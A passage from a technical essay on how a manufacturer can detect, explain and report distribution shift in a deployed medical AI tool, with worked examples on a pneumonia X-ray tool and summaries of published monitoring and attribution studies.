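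Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing the fixed cut-offs with a tolerance that the firm sets in advance, such as a shift of no more than five percentage points in any category. Their test checks whether the data show a change larger than the tolerance, after allowing for sample size. The ten-point trigger in the X-ray plan is also a tolerance, but it doesn't allow for chance. Du Pisanie and Visagie set a tolerance too, but divide each change by the original share. On that scale, emergency exams rose by 50%, outpatient exams fell by 40% and inpatient exams rose by 25%. A manufacturer with a 20% tolerance would have to investigate the rise in inpatient exams, which is too small to set off the ten-point trigger. A relative tolerance can flag very small changes in tiny segments, because a rise from 1% to 2% counts as 100%.

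Tolerances are easier to defend to a regulator than a PSI cut-off, because a reader can picture a ten-percentage-point change in the share of emergency patients and ask a doctor whether it matters.

### What other measures tell a reader

For a variable with a few categories, a table of shares gives the most information. It can show, for example, that the outpatient share fell from 50% to 30% and which categories grew. A table becomes hard to read with dozens of variables, which is the main reason to summarize.

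Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues suggest a simpler summary than the PSI. For each segment, the analyst takes the smaller of its old and current shares, then adds these up across segments. For the X-ray tool this overlap is 30% + 30% + 20% = 80%, so 20% of current exams would have to come from a different source to match the old mix. Like the PSI, the overlap doesn't show which segments changed, but its meaning is plain and it stays finite when a new scanner appears.

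The Wasserstein distance is useful for a variable such as age because it is in the variable's own units. It is the average distance the values in one population would have to move to match the other. If every patient is four years older than before, the distance is four years. It is also four years if half of them are eight years older and the rest are the same, so the manufacturer should also report the share of patients in each of a few age groups. The distance is sensitive to bad data. If 1% of patients are 60 but recorded as 999, those errors alone add more than nine years. It does not work for scanner models or exam sources, because there is no natural distance between, for example, an outpatient and an inpatient.

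The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 45% of patients in the approval data were 60 or younger, compared with 33% now, and the gap is smaller at every other age. The KS statistic is then 0.12, and the manufacturer can report that the largest gap is in the share of patients aged 60 or younger. But firms usually report only the p-value, which in a large sample can be tiny even for a trivial change. Like the Wasserstein distance, the KS test is also unsuitable for categories that have no order, such as the source of an exam.

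The analyst can also train a classifier to predict whether each exam came from the old or the new period. If the populations are the same, its AUROC will be about 0.5, which is no better than chance. For the X-ray tool, a classifier given only the source of each exam could reach about 0.61. A classifier given all the variables might do better, and the analyst could then examine which ones it relied on. It could also separate the periods using irrelevant variables, such as exam numbers that reveal the date.

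*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a tool that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its developers combined this kind of classifier with a KS test. The test gave a p-value below 0.001 when all the new images came from a different manufacturer's machines, but a borderline 0.05 when they all came from the emergency department. Such a monitor might well miss the X-ray tool's more gradual move toward emergency exams, which a simple count would reveal.

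In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues object that having to train a new classifier for every comparison is highly impractical for continuous monitoring. This would be much less of a problem for an annual report.

### Changes in combinations of variables

Combinations of variables can change even when each variable keeps the same distribution. For example, the manufacturer's exams could have the same overall distributions of patient age and machine type as before, but a different mix of ages on each type of machine.

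| | Approval data | Current exams |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or older, portable machine | 25% | 10% |
| 65 or older, fixed machine | 25% | 40% |
| Under 65, portable machine | 5% | 20% |
| Under 65, fixed machine | 45% | 30% |

In both columns, half of the patients are 65 or older and 30% of the images come from portable machines. Separate tables for age and machine type would therefore show no change, and both PSIs would be zero. The PSI for the four combinations of age and machine type is 0.48. The share of younger patients on portable machines has quadrupled, which could mean that the hospital now treats many more patients under 65 who are too ill to leave their beds.

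Pullu and colleagues tested this weakness on 20 artificial data streams from five families. The distribution of the inputs stayed fixed while the relation between the inputs and the outcome changed. The PSI and other one-variable measures detected no change in four of the five families, and detected it in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data were generated. Methods that compared whole rows of data detected the change in all five, but those rows included the true outcome, which the X-ray manufacturer often lacks. The experiment shows that one-variable measures can fail completely, but it doesn't show that a hospital could have detected the same changes from its inputs alone.

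On the Trendyol table, where the researchers also added artificial changes, their best whole-row method detected about 80% of the larger changes, with false alarms at 3% of the unchanged points. It could not reliably detect changes that affected fewer than 0.6% of rows. Methods like this return a distance without identifying the variables responsible. A manufacturer can use them to learn that some combination of variables has changed, but then has to look for it in tables like the one above.

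### Images

Hospital systems usually store *metadata* with each X-ray, such as the scanner model, the site, the imaging protocol and the patient's age. The manufacturer can count these like any other variables if the hospital shares them. But metadata can miss some changes, such as a software update that alters the contrast of every image but not the recorded scanner model.

Analysts examine the images themselves using *learned features*. A neural network condenses each image into a list of numbers, and a statistical test compares the lists from two periods. Kore and colleagues tested this on X-rays from 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020. One monitor used 512 numbers per image from a network trained to compress X-rays, a second used the diagnostic model's outputs for 14 findings, and a third combined both. They drew a normal sample of 4,000 images and a second sample in which they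 replaced 5% to 50% of the images with images from one group of patients.

The combined monitor detected a 5% replacement with patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% replacement to detect an increase in inpatients or in patients over 65. The 5% replacement raised the share of young adults from 6% to about 11%, while the 30% replacement raised the share of inpatients from 57% to about 70%. The researchers could not explain the difference in sensitivity. Young adults were a small group, which might have made their increase easier to detect, but outpatients were also a smaller group than inpatients, and an increase in outpatients was harder to detect. The researchers warn that such monitors could miss changes that affect particular groups of patients.

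Counting metadata would have worked much better in this case. With 4,000 exams in each period, the rise in inpatients from 57% to 70% gives a z-value of about 12, far above the conventional threshold of 2. If the hospital already records a variable, the manufacturer should count it directly rather than rely on a monitor to infer it from the images.

The features a monitor uses also affect which shifts it detects. Roschewitz and colleagues tested monitors on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, repeating each experiment 200 times. When disease became more or less common, monitors on the diagnostic model's outputs worked best. When the proportion of women among the chest X-rays changed, the output monitor detected fewer than 5% of the shifts. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, it detected 25% of the shifts with 250 exams, while monitors on features from neural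 networks detected at least 80%, except for one whose network had random weights. The networks that best detected subtle changes had been trained on images without diagnostic labels.

Kore and colleagues, by contrast, found the output monitor nearly as sensitive as the combined one. Their model had 14 outputs, while the chest X-ray model in the later work detected only pneumonia, so its outputs may have contained less information about the patient. A manufacturer whose tool detects a single disease has more reason to add learned features.

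Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that few publications describe practical experience of monitoring imaging algorithms, although the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own into practice since 2019. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual, reactive and ad hoc.

Learned features are hard to report because they have no names, and "Feature 212 rose by 0.3" would mean nothing to a regulator. The manufacturer could instead state that the images had changed, then repeat the comparison within each source of exam and each scanner model. If the difference disappeared, a change in the mix of sources and scanners would probably explain it. If outpatient images from the same scanner model still differed from those in the approval data, the manufacturer would know to look for a cause that the metadata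 doesn't record, and it could include a few old and new images for a radiologist to compare.

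## Reporting what kind of change it was and what caused it

The X-ray tool's manufacturer can count exams to find out which inputs changed and by how much. To choose a remedy, it also needs to know whether disease has become more common or the tool has started making more mistakes. The inputs and outputs alone are often consistent with both explanations.

### One flag rate with two explanations

Suppose the tool flags 90% of exams with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and 10% of exams without it (its false positive rate). If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the tool flags 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of all exams. If it later flags 26%, either pneumonia has become twice as common or the false positive rate has risen to 18.9%.

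| Per 1,000 exams | Before | Pneumonia doubles | False positive rate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| False flags | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| All flags | 180 | 260 | 260 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 69% | 35% |

If pneumonia has doubled, the tool works as well as before and the hospital may need more staff. If the false positive rate has risen instead, about two flags in three are wrong, and the manufacturer should look for a fault. A combination of the two, such as a prevalence of 15% with a false positive rate of 14.7%, could also explain the change. Better sensitivity alone could not, because a tool that caught every case would flag only 19% of exams.

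Outcome labels can quickly distinguish the two explanations. Radiologists who checked 50 randomly chosen flagged exams would expect to confirm pneumonia in about 35 if pneumonia had doubled and in about 17 if the false positive rate had risen. They should also check some exams that the tool did not flag. Suppose pneumonia had doubled but the tool now caught only 45% of cases. Correct flags would still number 90 per 1,000 exams, so the flagged exams would look the same as in the table's last column. But the radiologists would find pneumonia in about 15% of unflagged exams, instead of about 1%.

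A wrong guess about what changed can do harm. Roschewitz and colleagues note that hospitals can often correct for a prevalence shift with a simple adjustment to the model's outputs. But if the images have changed instead, the same adjustment can make the model's probabilities much less accurate.

### Estimating prevalence from the tool's outputs

Statisticians can estimate the new prevalence without any labels if they assume that nothing else has changed. They subtract the false positive rate from the flag rate and divide by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate:

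(0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%

*Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) describes the general version for several diagnoses. The analyst uses labeled reference cases to measure how often the model mistakes each diagnosis for each of the others, then solves a set of linear equations for the new frequency of each diagnosis.

The formula gives 20% whenever the tool flags 26% of exams, even if pneumonia is no more common than before and the false positive rate has risen instead, so the result can't be used to test the formula's assumption. Even if the assumption holds, a sample of 500 exams leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points. The tool must also flag sick and healthy patients at different rates, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states this condition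 more generally.

Another common method, expectation-maximization, starts from the old prevalence and adjusts each patient's probability of disease to match that prevalence. It then averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new prevalence, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) introduces a method that consistently estimated prevalence more accurately than expectation-maximization. The tests used handwritten digits and small photographs with different amounts of prevalence shift, so they are little guide to how well the method would work in a hospital where prevalence has shifted and the scanner is also new.

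Roschewitz and colleagues use the images to check whether prevalence explains the whole change. After detecting a shift, they estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs. They then resample the reference images to match that prevalence and compare the learned features again. If the difference disappears, they classify the change as a prevalence shift. If it remains, the images must have changed in another way, and they compare the outputs again to see whether prevalence changed too.

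With 500 new images, the procedure correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average. It identified changes in the mix of scanners 89% of the time, using 250 exams for mammograms. When prevalence changed along with the scanners or the patients, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but the experiments contained only the kinds of shift that the procedure can identify. The procedure has no category for concept drift, such as a change in how doctors define pneumonia, which could leave the images the same. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a different group of patients. In a small sample, it could miss a subtle change in the images and attribute the whole shift to prevalence.

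### Locating the variables that changed

For tabular data, analysts can look for changes in *conditional distributions*, meaning the distribution of one variable given the others. In the earlier example of age and machine type, neither variable's overall distribution changed, but the share of images of patients under 65 that came from portable machines has risen from 10% in the approval data to 40%.

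Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*, trained a neural network to find the variables responsible for a shift. They trained it on 1,350 data sets, altering up to a quarter of the variables in each, and tested it on others with between 8 and 198,473 variables, of which they had altered 5%, 10% or 25%. It reached an average F1 score of 0.89. Methods that examine one variable at a time failed completely when only the relations between variables had changed.

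The network relies on the assumption that some variables have not shifted. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor or a broken data feed, which are among the problems the researchers had in mind. It is less reasonable when a hospital has more emergency patients, because age, machine type and disease may all change together. Even with two variables, the cause can be ambiguous. If the analyst drops either age or machine type from the example, the other matches the approval data, so the statistics cannot show which of the two is responsible.

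*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) presents a method for finding variables whose relation to the outcome has changed. The method needs outcome labels from both periods. It keeps the old model fixed and searches for a small set of variables whose influence must change for the model to fit the new outcomes.

They tested it on three sets of hospital data in which they had changed the influence of known variables. When only a few variables had changed, the best version separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99. In one of the data sets, 100 labeled cases from the new period were enough to find more than half of the changed variables, and 500 were enough to find over 85%. A manufacturer might therefore be able to find most of the changed variables with a few hundred confirmed diagnoses.

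They also compared COVID-19 hospitalizations before and after the Omicron variant. The variable that changed most was respiratory failure, which had become less strongly associated with hospitalization. Virology and clinical studies suggest this was because Omicron was less able to infect lung cells, but the method itself found only that the association had weakened.

### Describing a shift as a mapping

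A shift may be easier to understand as a set of instructions for turning the old data into the new. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2022) describes a way to find a mapping from the old data to the new that moves the data as little as possible and is simple enough to read. One type of mapping changes only a few variables. Another divides the cases into a few groups and moves every case in a group by the same amount.

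They score a mapping by the share of the shift it explains, which is the percentage by which applying it to the old data reduces the Wasserstein distance to the new data (calculated here with squared distances). Suppose half of the X-ray patients were 30 and half were 60, and the older half are now 68. The squared distance is (0² + 8²)/2 = 32. Adding four years to everyone matches the rise in average age but leaves each half four years off, for a squared distance of 16, so that mapping explains 50% of the shift. Adding eight years to only the older group explains all of it.

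Kulinski and Inouye applied the method to US census data from 1994, treating men as the old population and women as the new one. On average, women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn more than $50,000. Using a mapping with four groups, they found the largest gap among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where nearly 100% of men and 38% of women earned more than that amount. A manufacturer could use the same approach to find a change concentrated in one group of patients.

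The mappings explained much less with text. In a comparison of online comments about women with comments about men, the ten most useful words explained only 17% of the difference. Without that percentage, a reader could easily mistake the ten words for a full description.

A mapping also doesn't follow individual people. In the example, the hospital received different patients; the 60-year-olds did not turn 68. Kulinski and Inouye warn that readers may take such explanations as causal when they probably show only correlations. The mapping depends on units too, because a variable with large numerical values can dominate the distance.

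### Attributing a change to mechanisms

Causal methods begin with a *causal graph*, a diagram of which variables influence others. For the X-ray tool, the source of an exam influences whether technicians use a portable machine, and the machine influences the image. The analyst replaces one part of this process at a time with its new version and recalculates the result.

Suppose that in the approval data, technicians used portable machines for 20% of emergency patients, 80% of inpatients and no outpatients. Emergency patients made up 30% of patients and inpatients 20%, so portable images were 0.30 × 20% + 0.20 × 80% = 22% of all images. Technicians now use the machines for 40% of emergency patients, and the shares of emergency patients and inpatients have risen to 45% and 25%. Portable images now make up 0.45 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 38%, a rise of 16 points.

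| | Due to the mix of patients | Due to technicians' practice |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 7 points | 9 points |
| Change the practice first | 10 points | 6 points |
| Average of both orders | 8.5 points | 7.5 points |

Many methods average each cause's credit over all the orders, which gives the *Shapley value*. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* that some of the orders may be causally impossible. Patients arrive before technicians choose a machine, so the researchers' approach would change the patient mix first. The main cause of the rise would then be the technicians' practice, whereas the Shapley value gives more credit to the patient mix. A report that names the main cause should therefore state how the analyst divided the credit.

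The graph matters even more. In simulations where Zhou and colleagues knew the true causes, a standard graph-based method ranked them correctly when it had the right graph, but failed when arrows were wrong or missing. With only 30 observations, it was unreliable even with the right graph. On real sales data from an online store, it disagreed with a simpler method common in business. For one seller, the two methods swapped the contributions of page views and of the rate at which visits led to purchases, and nobody knew the true contributions.

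Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied software that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using scans of 53 patients from four centers with lesions marked by seven experts. When they tested the software against a different expert's markings, they attributed a 7.4% loss in accuracy to the markings and 1.6% to the scans. When they tested it on data from a different center, they attributed a 6.5% loss to the scans and 2.6% to the markings.

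The larger figure was in the expected place both times. But the estimates varied so much (±8.9% for the 7.4% and ±9.1% for the 6.5%) that a single comparison could easily suggest the wrong cause. The experiment also shows that a model can seem to get worse because someone else has started labeling the cases. The X-ray tool's manufacturer should check for this before it reports concept drift.

*ShapShift* (2026) attributes a change in a model's average prediction to changes within subgroups, such as a change in the share of emergency patients who are over 65. The method works without outcome labels, so it can help explain why the X-ray tool's scores rose but cannot show whether the higher scores are correct.

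### Differences described in words

AI models that process images and text can propose, in ordinary language, differences between two sets of data. *RadDiff* (2026) uses this approach to list radiology findings that are more common in one set of images than in another. Its developers built a benchmark of 57 pairs of image sets with expert-validated differences. For the X-ray tool, such a system might propose that more of the new images show breathing tubes, a change the hospital's metadata may not record.

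Current models cannot compare thousands of images at once, so these systems work from small samples. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), a model receives 20 images from each set and suggests ten differences, then repeats this twice with new samples. A separate step scores all 30 suggestions against the full sets and ranks them. Small samples can easily miss rare changes. If 2% of the new images had an unusual feature, a sample of 20 would have only a 33% chance of including it.

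A proposal is only a hypothesis, though fluent wording can make it sound more certain. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a language model to check every document in two sets for the proposed property and accepts a difference larger than 1%. That threshold is too low for small data sets. If each set has 1,000 documents and half of them have the property, chance alone would produce a gap of more than one percentage point in the proposed direction about a third of the time.

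*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to compare the outputs of two language models. The procedure generates a hypothesis from one part of the data and tests it blind on another, so the data that produced a chance pattern cannot also be used to confirm it.

The manufacturer could do the same with X-rays. It would generate proposals from some of the images, then ask radiologists to look for the proposed feature in other images, without telling them which period each image came from. If they found breathing tubes in 5% of the old images and 15% of the new ones, the report could give those figures and mention the AI system only as the source of the idea. The approach also works on text, including summaries of what people ask a chatbot.

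### From a statistical pattern to an operational cause

All these methods produce a statement about data, such as "portable images became more common among younger patients". An *operational cause* is an event that somebody can date and possibly reverse, such as a new scanner, a referral rule or a lender's marketing campaign.

Absolute numbers can narrow down the possible events, because different events can produce the same percentages. Suppose the hospital originally sent the tool 1,000 exams a month: 500 outpatient, 300 emergency and 200 inpatient. Emergency exams now make up 45% of the total and outpatient exams 30%. If the hospital still sends 300 emergency exams, outpatient exams must have fallen to 200, perhaps because a new outpatient clinic doesn't use the tool. If it still sends 500 outpatient exams, emergency exams must have risen to 750, and a busier emergency department is more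 likely.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes an order of steps for finding the cause of a shift. The firm first identifies which part of its system the shift came from, and so which team should investigate. That team looks for a faulty component, such as a failed data job. If it finds none, the firm considers outside events. The firm may also conclude "cannot determine". A form for regulators should allow the same answer, because a firm that must name a cause may name a convenient one. The researchers have not yet evaluated the approach.

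Finding the cause depends on records of what happened. The manufacturer could ask each hospital for a *change log*, like the one the OCC once recommended to banks, that records the date and site of each change, what changed and who made the change. The log should cover referral rules and the routing of exams as well as scanners and software.

Interviews can reveal changes that nobody thought to log. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists new treatment guidelines and a switch of laboratory hardware among the changes that can make a model fail. A laboratory manager may not know that a prediction model uses the laboratory's results, and so has no reason to tell the model's manufacturer about new equipment. The interviewer should ask what changed in the relevant months before mentioning a suspected cause, because people readily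 agree with a plausible explanation.

Timing alone is weak evidence of what caused a shift, since hospitals change something almost every month. Comparisons between sites or groups are stronger evidence. If the flag rate rose at the one hospital that updated its scanners and stayed level at nine others, a regional outbreak of pneumonia is an unlikely explanation. Similarly, if a lender finds that only the applicants who came through a marketing campaign differ from earlier applicants, the campaign probably explains the shift.

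*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for clinicians on AI in heart imaging, also recommends finding the precise cause of a decline before refining a model. *High Time for Pathology AI*, another source of guidance for clinicians, treats retraining as an option only after such an investigation. If the manufacturer retrained the X-ray tool on images from a badly configured scanner, the tool could get worse again when somebody fixed the scanner.

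### A cause that researchers found

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a breast screening AI began recalling about four times as many cases after an upgrade to the image processing software. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. The recall rate returned to normal when the researchers adjusted the AI's decision threshold.

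The successful adjustment does not prove the cause, because a higher threshold lowers the recall rate regardless of why it rose. The timing and the measurable change in the images are better evidence of the cause. A rise in cancer is an implausible explanation. In the NHS study of Google's system, only 1.7% of the women had a cancer found at that screening or in the following 39 months, so cancer would have to become many times more common to quadruple recalls.

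Image files can help show when such upgrades happened. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings that 498 British mammography systems stored in their image files between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models of machine, each with two to seven versions of the workstation software. The manufacturer of an AI tool could use these version numbers to check a hospital's change log. It would need to know where each machine maker stores the processing settings, because the location varies.

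The audit used images of a *phantom*, a test object that hospitals scan to check image quality. Unlike patients, a phantom doesn't change, so any change in its image must come from the equipment or its settings. On one machine, the phantom's image had higher contrast after a processing update. Hospitals could keep such images from before and after every update. Mackenzie and colleagues caution that processing may affect a phantom differently from breast tissue, so the manufacturer should also run the AI on patients' images processed with both the old and new versions, if the hospital has kept the raw data.

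The cause was less certain in the trial of Google's system. When the researchers first ran it on live cases, it recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. They had set the threshold using data from 2016, and the live cases came from 2023. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also reports a separate analysis of past mammograms, in which the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same maker. But the women scanned on the newer machines may also have differed in other ways, so a report should describe the machines only as a plausible cause.

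*The impact of updated imaging software*, a study of breast ultrasound at several centers, found that some models performed well on images from updated software while others performed poorly. A manufacturer therefore cannot show that an update is harmless to its own model by pointing out that another company's tool still works.

### Wording for the report

A useful statement of cause gives the evidence for it, the assumptions behind that evidence and the other explanations that remain possible. For a rise in flags at one hospital, the X-ray manufacturer might write:

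> At Hospital A, the tool flagged 18% of exams in February and 26% in April. The probable cause is an update to the scanners' image processing on March 3. The flag rate rose within two days of the update and did not rise at the nine hospitals that kept the old software. Two radiologists reviewed 200 randomly chosen flagged exams from April without knowing the date or the suspected cause. They found pneumonia in 72 (36%), compared with 50% of flagged exams in the approval data. This conclusion assumes that the radiologists used the same definition of pneumonia as the approval study and that the hospital's log lists every change to its scanners. The evidence does not rule out other changes. Nobody reviewed unflagged exams, so pneumonia may also have become more common while the tool missed more of it. On March 10, the hospital began to X-ray more patients with a cough, which may explain part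 of the rise.

A regulator could check each of these statements by asking for the log, the radiologists' readings or the flag rates at the other nine hospitals. It could also ask the manufacturer to review some unflagged exams, which would address the most worrying gap.

The word "probable" should have a fixed meaning. The manufacturer could reserve it for cases in which a comparison supports the cause, either between sites or between two versions of the same images. If only the dates match, it should write that the rise "followed" the update. If it has no outcome labels, it should not name a kind of shift at all:

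> The tool flagged 18% of exams in February and 26% in April. The manufacturer has no confirmed diagnoses for April, so it does not know whether pneumonia became more common or the tool made more errors. Radiologists will review 100 flagged and 200 unflagged exams by June 30.

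## Reporting what the change did to performance

Suppose the X-ray tool's manufacturer has true diagnoses for exams from both periods. The tool was wrong on 6.8% of exams in the approval data and 8.7% a year later. The rise could come from harder exams, worse results on the same kinds of exam, or both. The size of the shift in the inputs is a poor guide to the cause, or even to whether errors would rise at all.

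### Why large shifts can be harmless and small ones harmful

The shift in the tool's exams has a PSI of 0.174, which measures the size of the shift but not its effect on accuracy. If the tool were equally accurate on outpatients, emergency patients and inpatients, the shift would leave its overall error rate unchanged. An equally large shift toward outpatients would probably reduce errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes the same point about another common distance measure, which has no sign even though a change in accuracy can be good or bad. Small shifts can also do a lot of damage, as when a barely visible change in image sharpness quadrupled a breast screening system's recalls.

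The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to score more than 5 million patients a year for their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) compared its scores from 2016 and 2020. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, including office visits, hospital stays and blood test results. The algorithm's accuracy was 89.9% in both years and its AUROC was stable. But among the patients it ranked in the riskiest tenth, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

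The outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, and this explains the drift more simply than the 19 shifted inputs do. The algorithm always flags a tenth of patients, and in both years it caught about 48% of those who went on to have the outcome. At the lower rate, the share of correct flags should be about 0.48 × 3.0% / 10% = 14.4%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. They suggest that the shifted inputs also contributed, but the lower rate leaves little of the drift for them to explain, and the drift was no smaller when the researchers retrained the algorithm without the inputs they suspected.

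Even concept drift can have mild effects. In a registry of intensive care patients from 2010 to 2020, *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between eras. These changes partly canceled each other out, so a model fitted to the earlier patients still ranked later ones about as well, although its predicted risks were off overall.

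Credit data show a similar pattern. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The best model's AUROC was 0.65 on held-out 2013 loans and 0.66 on the 2016 loans. But the recorded default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the models' predicted probabilities were wrong by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A lender that used the scores only to rank applicants would have seen no drop in performance, but one that used them to set interest rates would have charged too little. Shifting all predictions by one constant removed 64% to 93% of the error, but calculating that constant required the 2016 default rate.

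A report therefore needs more than one measure of performance, chosen to suit how people use the system. For the X-ray tool, the report should give missed disease and false alarms separately, because a hospital can tolerate more of one than the other. If doctors read the tool's probabilities, the report should also show whether patients given a 20% chance of pneumonia have it about 20% of the time.

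### Splitting the rise in errors

In the approval data, the tool's error rate was 4% for outpatients, 8% for emergency patients and 12% for inpatients. Among current exams, the emergency rate has risen to 10% and the others have not changed. Each cell in the table is a source's share of exams multiplied by its error rate, so each column adds up to an overall error rate.

| Source of exam | Old mix, old error rates | New mix, old error rates | New mix, new error rates |
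|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Emergency | 2.4% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Inpatient | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| **All exams** | **6.8%** | **7.8%** | **8.7%** |

The middle column is the error rate expected from the new mix if the tool had performed in each segment as it did in the approval study. The rise from 6.8% to 7.8%, or 1.0 percentage point, is the *mix effect*. The further rise to 8.7%, or 0.9 points, is the *within-segment effect*, and all of it comes from emergency exams.

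The manufacturer could also change the error rates first. The old mix with the new error rates gives an overall error rate of 7.4%, so the within-segment effect becomes 0.6 points and the mix effect 1.3. The two orders differ by 0.3 points because emergency exams became both more common and more error-prone. Their share of exams rose by 15 percentage points and their error rate by 2, and 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. Someone has to assign those 0.3 points to one effect, divide them between the two or report them separately.

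A report should state which order it uses and keep to it from year to year. Otherwise a manufacturer could choose the order that makes its tool look better, for example by reporting 0.6 points of deterioration instead of 0.9. Changing the mix first is more practical because a regulator can reproduce the 7.8% from the published approval results and a count of current exams. The rest of the change is then the part that those results don't account for.

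The overall error rate alone can hide a problem. If the mix had instead moved to 60% outpatient, 25% emergency and 15% inpatient, the overall rate would be 6.7%, slightly better than at approval, even though results for emergency patients had worsened. Dolin and colleagues warn about averages for this reason.

### How the choice of segments affects the split

A within-segment effect can appear even when the model reads every kind of image as well as it did before. Suppose that among emergency patients, the tool makes errors on 6% of images from fixed machines and 16% of images from portable ones, and that neither rate has changed. If the share of emergency patients imaged on portable machines has doubled from 20% to 40%, as in the earlier example, the emergency error rate rises from 8% (0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 16%) to 10%.

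If the manufacturer divides exams by both source and machine type, no segment has a higher error rate than before, and the entire 1.9-point rise is a mix effect. Both reports would be correct, but the one with finer segments would help the manufacturer find a remedy, such as better training data from portable machines, while the other might lead it to look for a fault that doesn't exist. The manufacturer should choose its main segments in advance, as it does for the PSI, and then examine any segment whose error rate has changed.

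### Published ways to do the split

Economists have made this kind of calculation since the 1970s, for example to divide a pay gap between two groups into a part explained by differences in their characteristics and a part explained by differences in how employers reward the same characteristics. Researchers later adapted it to models with many inputs, which have too many segments to list in a table.

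*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains a change in performance by changing the data in three steps. The method first replaces the old distribution of a few baseline variables with the new one, then does the same for the distribution of the remaining inputs given those variables, and finally for the relation between inputs and outcome. With source as the baseline variable and machine type as the remaining input, it would attribute 1.0 point of the X-ray tool's rise to source, 0.9 to machine type and none to the relation between inputs and outcome. Two of the five researchers work at the FDA's device center.

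One test of the method used a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The model's accuracy was 70% on general patients and 53% on patients with heart failure. The average of nearly every input differed significantly between the two groups, so a list of shifted inputs would have been little help. The decomposition attributed most of the loss in accuracy to the mix of patients and, within that, mainly to two diagnoses related to drug use and mental health. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients had a history of substance use.

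A second model, which predicted who had public health insurance, fell from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. Most of the drop came from a change in how the inputs related to the outcome. Income was the largest contributor, perhaps because living costs differ between the states. Retraining on a reweighted version of the old data might help the hospital model, but the insurance model would need new data from Louisiana.

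An earlier method avoids choosing an order. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, construct a shared population that gives most weight to cases common in both periods. If a segment's old and new shares are *p* and *q*, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). For the X-ray tool, the shared population is about 39% outpatient, 38% emergency and 23% inpatient. The calculation then has three steps:

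- Moving from the old mix to the shared one, with the old error rates, raises the error rate from 6.80% to 7.36%.
- Switching to the new error rates raises it to 8.11%.
- Moving from the shared mix to the new one raises it to 8.70%.

The middle step is the within-segment effect, and the other two add up to the mix effect.

| Method | Mix effect | Within-segment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 1.0 | 0.9 |
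| Change the error rates first | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Use a shared population | 1.15 | 0.75 |

Cai and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicted employment from census data. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They attributed 6.3 points of the loss, with a standard error of about one point, to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, and about 2 points to a change in the mix of people. They knew the cause because they had deliberately withheld education from the model, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, it was 70% accurate in Maryland.

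Both the method and the simple table work only for measures that average a score over individual cases, such as an error rate, and not directly for the F1 score. They also need some overlap between the populations. If a hospital's new scanner produces images unlike any in the approval data, there is no old error rate for them, so the manufacturer should report those exams on a separate line instead of counting them toward either effect.

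### Estimates before the diagnoses arrive

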